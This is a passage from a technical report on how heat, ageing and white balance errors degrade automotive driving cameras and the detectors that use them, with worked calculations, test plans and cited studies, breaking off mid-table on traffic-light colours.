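Because the pattern is stable, a camera can subtract a stored image taken in darkness, called a dark frame. *Scientific CMOS sensors in Astronomy* (2023) examined warm pixels on two Sony sensors and found no meaningful change in their dark signal over at least three weeks. But the dark frame has to match the current temperature. If the dark current doubles every 7 °C, a frame recorded 7 °C too cold removes only half of the dark signal.

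Abarca and Theuwissen avoided this problem by measuring the temperature inside the pixel array and calculating a matching dark frame. At 50 °C and an exposure of one second, this reduced the median dark signal from 300 electrons to 50 and its spread from 40 to 15. A factory dark frame also becomes outdated as the camera ages and develops more hot pixels.

### Focus and alignment

A lens forms a sharp image at only one distance behind it, and most driving cameras fix the sensor at that distance. When the camera heats up, the lens elements expand and bend light slightly differently, and the housing also expands, moving the lens relative to the sensor. The point of best focus then shifts off the sensor, which blurs fine detail.

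If 10 millimetres of aluminium separate the lens from the sensor, heating the aluminium by 60 °C lengthens it by about 14 micrometres. With an f/2 lens, this shift in focus spreads a point of light into a disc about 7 micrometres across, which is more than two pixels on a sensor with 3-micrometre pixels. Lens designers choose materials whose expansions partly cancel, so a real camera should blur less.

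Engineers describe sharpness with the modulation transfer function (MTF), the share of a pattern's contrast that survives in the image. This share depends on how fine the pattern is. In *Evaluation of thermally induced change in sharpness of automotive cameras*, Pandey, Unruh and colleagues heated 10 automotive lenses on the measuring instrument and tested them at 60 line pairs per millimetre. Each line is then about 8 micrometres wide, or nearly three 3-micrometre pixels. The MTF changed by about 10% between room temperature and 85 °C. If that is a relative loss, a pattern that kept 50% of its contrast in the cool lens would keep about 45% in the hot one.

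Their simulations, which they checked against these measurements, also showed two kinds of blur, astigmatism and coma. Both suggest that the lens had deformed unevenly or that an element had tilted. This blur can be worse on one side of the image than on the other, so measuring only at the centre can miss the worst of it.

A 10% change is modest, and ten samples are too few to show how bad the worst lens in a production run would be. But a focus shift, unlike dark current, affects bright objects as much as dark ones. On a hot afternoon, a distant pedestrian may be sharp enough for the detector in one car and slightly too soft in another, even though both images have almost no noise. At dusk, the camera may still be hot, and the image may then be both blurred and noisy.

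Heat can also change where a camera appears to point, for example by bending its bracket or the windscreen in front of it. In *Optical Performance of ADAS Camera under Thermal-Induced Structural Deformation of Windshield*, Patke and Loya simulated a heated windscreen and found significant changes in image quality, using measures that included MTF and image displacement. Their result supports testing the camera behind its windscreen, but a simulation does not establish how far a real image moves.

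Small angular errors matter because some systems estimate distance from the point where a pedestrian's feet meet the road. For a camera 1.3 metres above a flat road, a vertical error of 0.1° makes a pedestrian at 50 metres appear about 3.5 metres nearer or farther. This can happen even when the detector reports the pedestrian with full confidence.

### How hot the camera gets

The examples above use assumed temperatures of 67 °C and 85 °C. Published figures for driving cameras are mostly ratings, which give the range a component has to withstand. Padilla, writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments, says image sensors are typically rated for −40 °C to 105 °C in the surrounding air and up to 125 °C in the chip itself. He describes automotive cameras as small sealed boxes, often without active cooling, where heat builds up quickly.

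Temperature ratings do not show how often a camera reaches 85 °C, or whether it is still that hot at dusk. There appear to be no public measurements of image sensor temperature behind the windscreens of parked cars. A carmaker can collect them cheaply by logging sensor temperature in cars parked in the sun, and for a while after the driver sets off and the air conditioning starts. The cooling curve is particularly important because it determines how far the car drives with a hot camera.

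The temperature should be measured as close to the chip as possible, because the chip heats itself and is usually warmer than the air around it. If the difference is 20 °C and dark current doubles every 7 °C, an engineer who uses the air temperature will underestimate the dark current about sevenfold. The sensor's built-in thermometer is closer to the heat source but can be wrong by up to 6 °C, according to Padilla. At the same doubling rate, that error alone makes the expected dark current uncertain by up to a factor of 1.8 in either direction.

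At its rated temperature limit, the camera may not deliver an image. Padilla notes that the control unit then has to reduce the sensor's power or shut it down. Below that limit, the camera keeps running, but the image gets worse.

### A climate-chamber test

An engineer can use a climate chamber to hold the camera at a chosen temperature while keeping the test chart and lighting the same. Image Engineering's *Climate-Controlled Testing for Automotive Camera Systems* describes this setup. A sensible plan for a driving camera starts at 25 °C, goes down to −40 °C in a few steps, then returns to 25 °C and rises in 10 °C steps to the rated limit. The steps are smaller at the warm end because dark current changes fastest there.

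After each temperature change, the camera needs time, called the soak time, to reach a steady temperature throughout. *Characterization of Low Light Performance of a CMOS sensor* (2021) allowed one hour between steps in a test at very low temperatures. An hour is a reasonable starting point for a car camera, but the sensor's temperature reading is a better guide than elapsed time. If dark current doubles every 7 °C, an error of 1 °C changes it by about 10%. The lens may still be settling after the sensor reading is steady, so the engineer should also repeat the sharpness measurement until it stops changing.

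The camera must be running during the soak, at the frame rate it uses on the road. Changing the exposure time can change the frame rate, which affects how much the chip heats itself. In *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor*, the testers adjusted the frame rate for this reason and kept the detector's temperature within 0.1 °C.

At each temperature, the engineer first takes dark frames, with the lens covered and every light leak sealed. *Performance of a focal plane detector for soft X-ray imaging spectroscopy* (2021) gives a usable scheme of 100 dark frames per temperature, with exposure times from 1 millisecond to 1 second. The engineer plots the average signal against exposure time. The slope of the line, which the fixed offset does not affect, is the dark current. A driving camera may not allow exposures as long as a second, but the series must include the exposures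 it uses at night.

The average of the 100 frames shows the fixed pattern, and the variation from frame to frame shows the random noise. Both measurements require raw images, because noise reduction and defective-pixel correction would hide much of what the test measures. Some sensors also use pixels shielded from light to estimate the average dark signal and subtract it on the chip. Their average signal may hardly rise with temperature, so the engineer has to infer the dark current from the increase in noise.

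The engineer then uncovers the lens and photographs test charts. Slanted black-and-white edges at the centre and corners are used to measure sharpness (MTF), grey patches to measure the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at different brightnesses, and colour patches to reveal any tint. A chart close to the camera is a poor test of a lens focused on the distance, so some testers use a collimator, which makes a nearby target appear far away. DXOMARK, a camera-testing company, offers one for tests from −40 °C to 125 °C that re-centres the camera at each temperature. Re-centring helps measure sharpness but removes the evidence of alignment drift, so the engineer should first record how far the target has moved.

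The chamber can cause measurement errors. *Innovative Test Method for Validating Image Quality Performance of Automotive Lenses* warns that moisture can condense in the light path when the camera is cold, and that the chamber can add to the measured focus shift. Dry air prevents the condensation. To detect focus shift added by the chamber, the engineer can measure a reference lens with known behaviour.

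The record for each temperature should include at least the following:

| Measurement | What to record |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Air, housing and sensor readings; soak time; frame rate |
| Dark signal | Median, spread and the highest 1% and 0.1% of pixels, in electrons per second |
| Individual pixels | Position and dark current of each hot pixel, so that its curve can be followed |
| Noise | SNR on each grey patch, including any switching points between exposures or charge stores |
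| Sharpness | MTF at the centre and corners, horizontally and vertically |
| Alignment | Movement of fixed target points, in pixels |
| Colour | Raw channel ratios on neutral patches, before white balance |

The test should include several cameras of the same model, and the raw images are worth keeping for later tests of the detector. The last step is to cool each camera to 25 °C and measure it again. If the sharpness or the hot-pixel map has not returned to what it was in the first measurement, the heat has changed the camera permanently.

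## Measuring how the camera ages

A climate chamber can permanently change a camera within days, and ordinary use does the same over years. The average car on US roads was 12.1 years old in 2021, according to a figure quoted in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA. Over that time, the image sensor develops defective pixels, the glass in front of it wears and clouds, and the parts that hold the lens and camera in place loosen. Each of these changes has to be measured separately. The data on sensor aging are by far the best, but they come from consumer cameras.

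### How fast hot pixels accumulate

Glenn Chapman, Israel Koren, Zahava Koren and their students have studied ageing sensors since the 2000s. *Identification of in-field defect development in digital image sensors* (Dudas, Wu and colleagues, 2007) found that four of five high-end cameras had developed defects in use. By 2012, the group had access to about 40 cameras and a database of photographs taken with them (Chapman, Koren and Koren, *Do more camera pixels result in a better picture?*). A permanent defect appears in the same place in every photograph taken after it develops, so researchers can use old photographs to work out when it arose.

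The fullest account is a thesis from the same group, *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?* (Meneses, 2021). It covers cameras ranging from Canon single-lens reflex models with pixels of about 7 micrometres to phones with 1.12-micrometre pixels. For each camera, the researchers used dark frames to measure the dark current of every suspect pixel, as in the climate-chamber test. They counted a pixel as hot only if its dark current was more than three times the measurement's statistical error, which rules out most random noise.

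Some hot pixels also have an offset, extra brightness that is present even at the shortest exposure. Meneses describes these as the most common type of permanent defect, and they are the type that matters most for a driving camera because its exposures last milliseconds. A large offset can make a pixel look permanently stuck at full brightness. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues concluded in *Hot Pixel Behavior as Pixel Size Reduces* that the "stuck high" pixels that develop in use are actually hot pixels with large offsets.

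New hot pixels appear at a nearly constant rate over a camera's life, according to *Improved correction for hot pixels in digital imagers* (Chapman, Thomas and colleagues, 2014). The rate depends strongly on the size of the pixels. The group's updated fit for CMOS sensors, as Meneses gives it, is

$$D = 10^{-1.12} \times S^{-3.15} \times \mathrm{ISO}^{0.522}$$

where D is the number of new defects per year per square millimetre of sensor, S is the pixel size in micrometres and ISO is the camera's gain setting. Halving the pixel size multiplies the defects per square millimetre by 8.9. Four times as many pixels now fit in the same area, so the share of pixels that go bad each year rises by a factor of 2.2.

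Quadrupling the ISO roughly doubles the number of visible defects, because higher gain reveals weak defects without damaging any pixels. Leung, Chapman and Choi (2010) used this to find defects in short-exposure photographs taken at high ISO, which gave them more old pictures to work with.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for car cameras. Applying the formula to two made-up but plausible automotive sensors gives the following number of hot pixels after ten years:

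| Sensor | At ISO 400 | At ISO 6400 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 megapixels, 3-micrometre pixels | 10 | 42 |
| 8 megapixels, 2.1-micrometre pixels | 59 | 250 |

These figures are rough. For an earlier version of the fit, Meneses's error bound on the leading constant alone is a factor of 1.8 in either direction. He also contradicts himself about the smallest pixels, writing in one chapter that data from pixels below 2 micrometres were too noisy to use in the model and in another that the updated model includes them. A car camera often runs hotter than a photographer's, which brightens hot pixels, but it uses shorter exposures, which make them less visible. Meneses is also concerned about self-driving cars, some of which manufacturers intend to last 20 years, but he has no measurements from cars.

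Even 250 hot pixels are only 0.003% of an 8-megapixel sensor, while the satellite cameras described earlier had 1.2% of their pixels masked as bad.

### Why pixels go bad

The group attributes the defects to cosmic rays, mainly neutrons that reach the ground and displace atoms in the silicon crystal. The damage lets extra current leak into the pixel. Most particles leave only a bright spot in a single frame, so a tester has to check that a suspected hot pixel appears in the same place in several frames.

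The evidence that cosmic radiation causes these defects is indirect but fairly strong. Defects that develop in use are scattered at random, while manufacturing defects tend to cluster. New defects also appear at a nearly constant rate, whereas a material that was slowly wearing out would probably fail faster as it aged. Leung, Chapman and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Detection of In-field Defect Growth in Image Sensors*, found more defects in cameras exposed to high levels of cosmic radiation. The single-frame spots also become more frequent with altitude.

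*Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that fits less well. Later work by Chapman's group found two bad pixels close together more often than expected by chance. A single particle that damages neighbouring pixels could explain this, but so could a weak spot in the sensor.

Gallon and colleagues simulate faults in spacecraft cameras, also using the data from consumer cameras. They point out that stronger radiation in space may produce a different mix of defects, which nobody has yet verified. Their simulation therefore doesn't independently support using the same data for cars.

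### How one bad pixel becomes nine

The simplest form of demosaicing, bilinear interpolation, estimates a pixel's missing colour by averaging the nearest pixels of that colour. A pixel directly between two red pixels gets the average of both as its red value, and a pixel in the middle of four gets the average of all four.

Suppose one red pixel reads 200 units too high. The error in the red channel of the finished image is then

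$$\begin{pmatrix} 50 & 100 & 50 \\ 100 & 200 & 100 \\ 50 & 100 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

One bad value has become a reddish spot of nine pixels, with errors totalling 800 units instead of 200. A bad green pixel causes less error because the Bayer pattern has twice as many green pixels as red or blue ones. Each of its four direct neighbours gets a green value averaged from four pixels, which is 50 units too high, so the spot is a cross of five pixels.

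More elaborate methods start from the bilinear result and correct it using the other colours or nearby edges, so the spot may have a different shape. *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage* (2019) reports that JPEG compression can enlarge the spot further. This enlargement affects a detector only if the car compresses the image before the detector receives it.

Defective-pixel correction is supposed to prevent this. A factory map of bad pixels does not include those that develop later (Sarkar, Ye and colleagues, *FixPix*, 2023), so the ISP has to find new ones itself. One common algorithm treats a pixel as defective if it has the highest or lowest value in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. If two hot pixels are next to each other, only the brighter one can have the highest value, and the other goes uncorrected.

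How often would this happen? If n hot pixels are scattered at random over N pixels, the expected number of pairs in which one pixel lies inside the 5 × 5 square around the other is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{24}{N}$$

For the 2-megapixel sensor with 42 hot pixels, this is about 0.01, so roughly one camera in 100 would have such a pair. For the 8-megapixel sensor with 250 hot pixels, it is about 0.09, or one camera in 11. Both figures are too low if defects cluster more often than chance. A pair can also affect a detection only if it overlaps something important in the image, such as a distant pedestrian. Such pairs are therefore very unlikely to cause a failure in any single test, but they could plausibly cause rare failures across a large fleet.

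Sarkar and colleagues trained a neural network to find bad pixels, including clustered ones, and tested it on raw photographs with artificially inserted defects. With 0.01% of the pixels altered, the lowest rate they tested, the network missed about 15% of the defects in single images from a Samsung phone. Combining nine images improved the detection rate by about 20%. On an 8-megapixel sensor, 0.01% would be 800 pixels, more than three times the ten-year extrapolation above. No one has yet measured how well the correction in a real car camera handles real defects after ten years.

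### Scratches, films and yellowing

Grit and wipers scratch the windscreen in front of a forward-facing camera. Cameras on the outside of the car have no windscreen to protect them, so washing and road dirt wear the lens and its anti-reflective coating. Plastics in the cabin release vapours that form a film on the inside of the windscreen. Sunlight can also yellow plastic lenses and adhesives.

Scratches, films and worn coatings all scatter light, so some of the light from a headlamp or low sun spreads over the rest of the image as a faint veil. The veil brightens dark areas and lowers contrast. Suppose the pedestrian's dark coat yields 40 photoelectrons per pixel and the road behind it 60, and a veil adds 100 to both. The difference is still 20, but with a read noise of 3 electrons, the noise on the coat rises from √49 = 7 to √149 ≈ 12. The ratio of difference to noise falls from 2.9 to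 1.6. For a dim object, a veil of scattered light therefore does the same harm as an equal amount of dark signal.

The veil depends on the lights in the scene. The same film may be harmless on an overcast day and serious when an oncoming car has its headlights on, so a contrast test needs a bright lamp in or just outside the picture. The usual sharpness test can miss the veil completely, because testers normally scale the MTF so that the coarsest pattern counts as 100%, which cancels out a veil that covers the image evenly.

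Yellowing mostly absorbs blue light, so the raw blue values fall over the years. White balance compensates by amplifying them, along with their noise. Comparing the raw colour ratios on a grey card with the factory values would reveal the yellowing.

Stowe and colleagues searched repair shops and junkyards for degraded parts, but the samples were too limited in variety and severity, so they made their own. They sandblasted some transparent plates to imitate pitting and scratches, tinted others, and coated others with the film from off-gassing plastic or with silicone sealant to imitate tree sap. They then placed the plates in front of cameras and lidars. Sandblasting, which blocks light, weakened the response of both sensors, while the sealant, which mainly bends light, generally had a milder effect.

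The plates make it possible to compare the same sensor with and without a given kind of wear, but they do not show how many years of driving produce that wear. The researchers started with deliberately extreme samples, because nobody knew how severe the degradation had to be to matter, and derived their low, medium and high levels from those. A "medium" scratch therefore does not correspond to a known number of years of driving, and a carmaker cannot use it to decide when to replace a windscreen.

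### Loose mounts and shifted lenses

Vibration loosens screws and brackets. Repeated heating and cooling strains joints between materials that expand by different amounts, such as a metal housing and the adhesive that holds the lens. Heat alone can shift the focus temporarily, but if the adhesive creeps or cracks, the focus shifts permanently. With the f/2 lens from the earlier example, a shift of 6 micrometres blurs a point of light over a whole 3-micrometre pixel.

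A bracket that sags or corrodes changes where the camera points. Stowe and colleagues measured the effect of a badly mounted camera by moving one from one sedan to another of similar size. The second sedan's windscreen had a slightly different slope, which left the camera tilted by a few degrees and a few centimetres too high or too low. They drove past a stationary car in a slalom at 15 miles per hour and compared the camera's estimate of its position with ground truth from accurate satellite positioning. With the camera misaligned, the estimates were off by a few metres, and the stationary car was detected at a shorter distance than before. The position errors were largest when the stationary car was far away.

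These measurements used an automotive camera, but the tilt came from a deliberate change of vehicle. A few degrees is also a large error for a slowly sagging bracket. At that tilt, estimating distance only from where an object meets a flat road would give errors much larger than a few metres, so the camera may have partly corrected for the tilt or also used other cues.

One of the carmakers and suppliers that Stowe and colleagues interviewed said its sensors continuously realign in software to compensate for small changes due to ageing. This works only within a set range, and it cannot restore focus, because shifting or rotating the image does not recover detail that the lens has blurred.

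### The 2021 study of sensor degradation

*Data driven degradation of automotive sensors and effect analysis* (Fleck, May and colleagues, 2021) is the work that most directly addresses ageing and perception together. It covers cameras, radars, lidars and other sensors, outside the car and in the cabin. The method is similar to an FMEA and is meant to include all relevant kinds of degradation.

Fleck and colleagues argue that the tests a component passes before production leave a validation gap. The tests show that the sensor itself is robust, but not how an AI-based detector will perform on the sensor's output once several kinds of degradation have combined in a way that depends on the car's history.

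Their abstract reports no experiment in which aged cameras missed more objects than new ones, and it doesn't quantify the loss of perception. The study is best read as an argument for measuring the effect. That argument still applied four years later, when Stowe and colleagues found little public research on how sensor degradation affects safety over a vehicle's lifetime.

### Ten years in six weeks

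Carmakers cannot wait ten years to find out how a camera ages, so they age it faster. Chemical reactions and diffusion speed up with temperature according to the same Arrhenius relation that governs dark current. The acceleration factor is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing replaces:

$$AF = \exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\mathrm{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\mathrm{test}}}\right)\right]$$

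E is now the activation energy of the ageing process.

If a camera stays at 40 °C throughout its life, the oven is at 105 °C and E is 0.7 eV, the acceleration factor is about 86. Six weeks (1,000 hours) in the oven then represent almost ten years (86,000 hours) of use. The result depends heavily on E, which engineers often have to assume. The same six weeks represent less than three years at 0.5 eV and 35 years at 0.9 eV. The result also depends on the temperature in use. At 0.7 eV, one hour at 85 °C ages the camera as much as 26 hours at 40 °C, so a few hot afternoons can age it more than weeks of mild weather.

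Damage from repeated heating and cooling follows a different rule, in which the size of the temperature swing matters most:

$$AF = \left(\frac{\Delta T_{\mathrm{test}}}{\Delta T_{\mathrm{use}}}\right)^m$$

The exponent m depends on the material and is often around 2 for solder. With m = 2, if the camera's temperature swings by 40 °C each day on the road and by 145 °C in each chamber cycle, one cycle replaces about 13 days on the road. Simulating ten years then takes about 280 cycles.

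Both formulas assume that the test speeds up the same process that occurs on the road. Too much heat can start a different one, for example by softening an adhesive that would never soften in use. Other processes do not speed up at all. Cosmic rays arrive at the same rate inside an oven as outside it, so the 8-megapixel sensor above would gain about 3 hot pixels during the six-week test, compared with 250 in ten years, and would wrongly appear to hardly age.

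Standard programmes also tend to apply heat, vibration, moisture and salt separately, often to different units. On the road, one kind of damage can lead to another. For example, years of temperature changes can crack a seal, letting in moisture that fogs the lens on cold mornings. A camera tested only with heat and another tested only with water may both pass. Applying the stresses one after another to the same unit helps, but the order matters, and there are too many orders to try them all.

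Stowe and colleagues chose their degradations partly because typical durability tests may not capture them. They searched the literature and found no established method for accelerated ageing of perception sensors. The companies they interviewed do test for ageing, for instance by comparing focus before and after a durability test or by driving a car on rough roads to simulate a lifetime of use in less time. The results are mostly not public, and staying within focus tolerance does not show that a camera still detects pedestrians as well as before.

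### Learning from old cars

No published long-term study appears to link the age of vehicle cameras to missed objects. A carmaker could start one without waiting for new cameras to age, by buying back cameras from cars that are two, five and ten years old. It would measure each camera in a temperature chamber at 25 °C and 85 °C, then record the same scenes with old and new cameras and run the same detector on both sets of recordings. It should also collect the piece of windscreen in front of each camera, because much of the optical wear is there.

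An old camera is usually also an old model, with larger pixels and a different lens, so comparing it with a current camera would confuse the effects of ageing with those of design. It needs to be compared with its own factory measurements or with an unused spare from the same production run. The sample will also miss cameras and windscreens that owners have replaced, which may include the worst cases, so the study should collect replaced parts from repair shops too.

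The number of old cameras that need testing depends on how rare the degradation is. If one ten-year-old camera in 100 has degraded badly enough to matter, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of including no degraded cameras. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 300 cameras.

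## Checking the white balance

A yellowed lens or a change in the light canAlter the proportions of red, green and blue in the raw image. White balance depends on an estimate of the light's colour, and even a new camera can get that estimate wrong if the scene is misleading. The image may then be sharp and have little noise, but show every object in the wrong colour.

### How the camera estimates the light

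White paper reflects orange light under some street lamps and bluish light in the shade. It looks white to people in both cases, but its color differs in the raw image. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) describes the usual correction. The camera gets the sensor's red, green and blue values for the light source from a preset or estimates them from the image. It then divides each pixel's red, green and blue values by the corresponding values for the light.

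The simplest way to estimate the light is the grey-world rule, which assumes that the colours in a scene average out to grey. Any imbalance between the channel averages must then come from the light. The camera usually leaves green alone and multiplies the other two channels by these gains:

$$g_R = \frac{\text{mean green}}{\text{mean red}}, \qquad g_B = \frac{\text{mean green}}{\text{mean blue}}$$

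*ISP meets Deep Learning* (2023) describes white balancing an image by assuming that its true average colour is grey as a common method in ISPs. The method helps even when the assumption is only roughly true. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it reduced the average pixel error of an image with a warm tint from 18.98 to 7.43. The remaining error came from a coloured circle that dominated the picture, so its true average was not grey.

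Suppose a car stops in white daylight in front of an orange wall that fills the view. The channel averages are 150 for red, 100 for green and 60 for blue, so the gains are 0.67, 1 and 1.67. The wall comes out grey, at 100, 100, 100. If a pedestrian then walks past in a grey coat of 100, 100, 100, the coat comes out a strong blue, at 67, 100, 167.

Paler objects also lose detail. If channel values are capped at 255, every blue value above 153 becomes 255, so a white van loses its shading in the blue channel.

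A better formula cannot completely solve this problem. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFE* that white light on a red surface produces the same pixel values as red light on a white surface. The estimator needs other evidence, such as a highlight that reflects the light unchanged, or prior knowledge of which lights and surfaces are likely.

### Learned estimators

Researchers measure the error as the angle between the true colour of the light, e, and the estimate, ê, treating both as vectors of red, green and blue:

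$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{e \cdot \hat{e}}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert \hat{e} \rVert}\right)$$

The angle depends only on colour, not brightness. For the orange wall, the true light is (1, 1, 1) and the estimate is (150, 100, 60), so the error is 19.6°.

Most current research uses neural networks trained on photographs in which the colour of the light is known. FC4 gives more weight to the parts of an image that are most informative about the light, and C4 refines its estimate in stages. GCC uses an image generator to paint a colour chart into the scene, then estimates the light's colour from the chart. According to *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021), C5 adapts to cameras it was not trained on and needs no labelled images from them. Manufacturers rarely disclose which method a production car uses.

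Lee and colleagues' own method, SAFE, is for scenes dominated by one colour. It first measures how varied the colours are, then decides how much to trust each clue about the light. They compared it with other methods on 1,271 such images and also tested it on a standard set of ordinary scenes:

| Method | Single-colour scenes, mean error | Single-colour scenes, mean of worst quarter | Ordinary scenes, mean error |
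|---|---|---|---|
| Grey world | 6.78° | 14.08° | 6.36° |
| C4 | 2.23° | 5.05° | 1.35° |
| SAFE | 1.94° | 4.66° | 2.23° |

Learned methods clearly reduce the errors, but the best method for single-colour scenes was not the best for ordinary ones. The average error on the worst quarter of images matters more to a carmaker than the overall mean, but it still covers hundreds of images, so it is a poor guide to the worst one in a million. The images also don't come from driving cameras.

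### What triggers an error on the road

**Dominant colours.** A wall can fill most of the view with one colour, and so can a lorry just ahead at a red light. Some methods look for a white surface instead of averaging. *Challenges in Hyperspectral Imaging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a related search for the most reflective surfaces in road scenes, used to estimate the brightness of the light. The search usually found road markings or white cars but sometimes picked the sky, and it had to reject traffic lights, illuminated signs and vehicle lights. A search for white has the same problem at night, when the brightest things in view are often coloured lamps.

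At sunset, direct sunlight is orange while the shadows receive mostly blue light from the sky, so one set of gains cannot make both look neutral. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives sunset as its example of a white balance shift but attributes the fault to the colour filter. Possenti and colleagues attribute it to the ISP, which is more plausible here, because a filter that passes orange light at sunset is working correctly.

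At night, an old sodium street lamp may light one side of the road orange while white headlamps light the other. A white balance set between the two leaves one side too orange and the other too blue. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RL-AWB*, explain that noise and mixed lighting make white balance estimates highly unstable at night, and that small changes in an algorithm's settings can produce very different results. They use a program to adjust two of those settings for each image. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) also describes white balance gains as often biased in low light.

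When a car leaves a tunnel, the light changes within a fraction of a second, but cameras usually adjust their white-balance gains gradually to avoid flicker. Suppose the camera removes 10% of the remaining error in each frame. At 30 frames per second, removing 90% of the error takes 22 frames, or 0.7 seconds. A car at 80 km/h travels about 16 metres in that time.

**Oscillation.** A faster control loop can overshoot if its measurements arrive late. If the camera tries to remove the whole error in each frame but measures it one frame late, an initial error of 1 produces the repeating sequence 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. At 30 frames per second, the image swings from too orange to too blue and back five times a second. Real control loops use smaller corrections, but engineers should still test them with sudden changes of light, because a still photograph cannot show oscillation.

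If each camera on a car estimates white balance separately, an orange lorry that fills the left camera's view may skew its estimate, while the front camera sees mostly grey road. A pedestrian who walks from one view into the other then appears to change colour, and a tracker that matches people by appearance may treat them as two people. Using one estimate for all cameras avoids this, but a shared estimate is wrong when one side of the car is in sunlight and the other is in shade.

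The sensors may also respond differently to the same light. *Improving Color Constancy by Discounting the Variation of Camera Spectral Sensitivity* (2016) found that learned estimators performed much worse on cameras whose colour response differed from that of the training camera. C5 and similar methods are designed to solve this problem.

If a camera's blue filter gradually lets through 10% less light, the grey-world rule compensates automatically, because the blue average also falls by 10%. A preset doesn't correct for the change, because its gains were set for the original filter. A learned estimator may also be wrong, since the ageing camera increasingly differs from the one in its training data. Grey world handles this kind of drift better than the other two methods, although it performs much worse in single-colour scenes.

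### Is the estimate wrong, or the hardware?

An engineer can separate these causes by photographing a chart of grey patches, from dark to bright, under a lamp of known colour. The camera has to save the raw image and the gains it chose. Repeating the factory measurement at the same sensor temperature gives the following possibilities:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Raw colour ratios match the factory values; gains are wrong only in some scenes | Estimation error in a healthy camera |
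| Raw colour ratios match; gains are wrong in every scene | Wrong stored gains or a software error |
| Raw colour ratios have shifted equally on all patches | Ageing of the filter, lens or windscreen |
| Raw colour ratios have shifted mainly on the dark patches | Black-level error |

A black-level error adds a fixed amount to each reading, while a faded filter removes a percentage of it. A black-level error that adds 2 units of blue raises a patch that should read 10 by 20%, but raises one that should read 200 by only 1%. Repeating the measurement without the windscreen shows whether the glass is causing a shift.

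A grey chart that fills the view can be used to check the hardware but not the grey-world rule, because the scene then averages to grey, exactly as the rule assumes. To test the rule, an engineer can place a small grey card in front of large orange, blue, red and green panels, one after another, under the same lamp. The gains should stay the same, so any change is an estimation error, which the engineer can measure from the grey card.

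The same method works outdoors. For *RL-AWB*, Lee and colleagues used a phone and a consumer camera to photograph 700 night scenes, each containing a colour chart, and calculated the true colour of the light from the chart's grey patches. A carmaker could do the same with its own cameras at tunnel exits and under street lamps, then remove the chart from the image before running the detector.

### What the wrong colours do to a neural network

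The best-known experiment, in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (Afifi and Brown, 2019), tested networks on images with the wrong white balance. Labelling a large new set of photographs would have taken too long, so Afifi and Brown altered images that already had labels. They had 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with ten other versions in five colour temperatures and two processing styles. For each labelled image, they found photographs in this set with similar colours and applied the same colour changes to the image.

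Applying this to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, produced 491,010 test images. Six networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs lost between 10.2 and 11.2 percentage points of accuracy.

The effect on segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, was smaller. The share of pixels classified correctly fell by 2.4 and 2.6 percentage points for two networks. Their intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap, fell by 2.3 and 3.1 points. These are averages over all ten versions, and usually one of the five colour temperatures was close to correct, so a severe error probably reduces both measures by more.

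Afifi and Brown also processed 518 raw photographs with real camera software, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on their simulated errors. The accuracy of AlexNet, an early image classifier, fell from 79.2% with automatic white balance to 73.4% with other settings, and that of a smaller network fell from 46.7% to 40.4%. The comparison excludes the automatic setting's failures, because the researchers removed the images in which it left a noticeable tint.

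Training on images with simulated white balance errors recovered most of the lost accuracy. AlexNet then scored 78.8% on the wrongly balanced photographs and 79.9% on the others. Correcting the test images without retraining raised its score from 73.4% to 77.2%.

The remedy can make a network less accurate on normal images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the same training raised AlexNet's accuracy on altered images from 52.6% to 67.0% but lowered its accuracy on normal images from 76.8% to 73.5%. A carmaker that trains its detector this way should therefore check that the detector has not become worse in ordinary daylight.

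None of these networks is a modern pedestrian detector, and no recent study appears to have measured how many pedestrians such a detector misses because of white balance alone. *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection* (Molloy, Deegan and colleagues, 2023) is closer to driving and reports tests of 14 popular detectors with different ISP settings, including hue and saturation. Changing the hue turns red into orange but leaves grey unchanged, whereas a white balance error also tints grey, so a detector's tolerance of hue changes does not establish its tolerance of white balance errors.

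### When shape is enough

One objection is that a pedestrian has the same outline in any colour. Detectors can work without colour at all, since some automotive sensors are monochrome. The small losses in segmentation also support the objection. Many ImageNet classes, by contrast, are animal breeds or species that differ partly in colour, so a loss of 10 points there does not imply a similar loss for pedestrians.

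A white balance error should also have a limited effect because multiplying a channel by a constant is reversible, as long as no values hit the maximum or get lost in rounding. The outline of the grey coat in front of the orange wall is still in the image. The network may give the coat a lower confidence score because it has seen few images with such colours, but more varied training can fix that. Training can't recover the outline of a white coat if the coat and the bright background behind it have both reached the maximum.

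The objection does not hold for objects whose meaning depends on colour. These include traffic lights, brake lights, the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, and the yellow lane markings that temporarily replace white ones at roadworks. Round signs with a red border and round blue signs also mean different things, although their symbols help to distinguish them.

#### Traffic lights

A simple colour rule shows how a white balance error can change the signal that the car reads. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, labels traffic lights by hue, a colour's position on a 360° circle. The ranges, converted to degrees, are 0 to 50 and 320 to 360 for red, 40 to 100 for yellow, and 100 to 190 for green. The rule agreed with human labels for 97.81% of 11,318 traffic lights, and most of its errors involved yellow.

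The following table applies the gains from the orange wall to three made-up but plausible lamps. It also applies the gains from a blue wall, whose averages of 60, 100 and 150 give gains of 1.67, 1 and 0.67.

| Lamp (red, green, blue) | Correct white balance | Orange wall | Blue wall |
|---|---|---|---|
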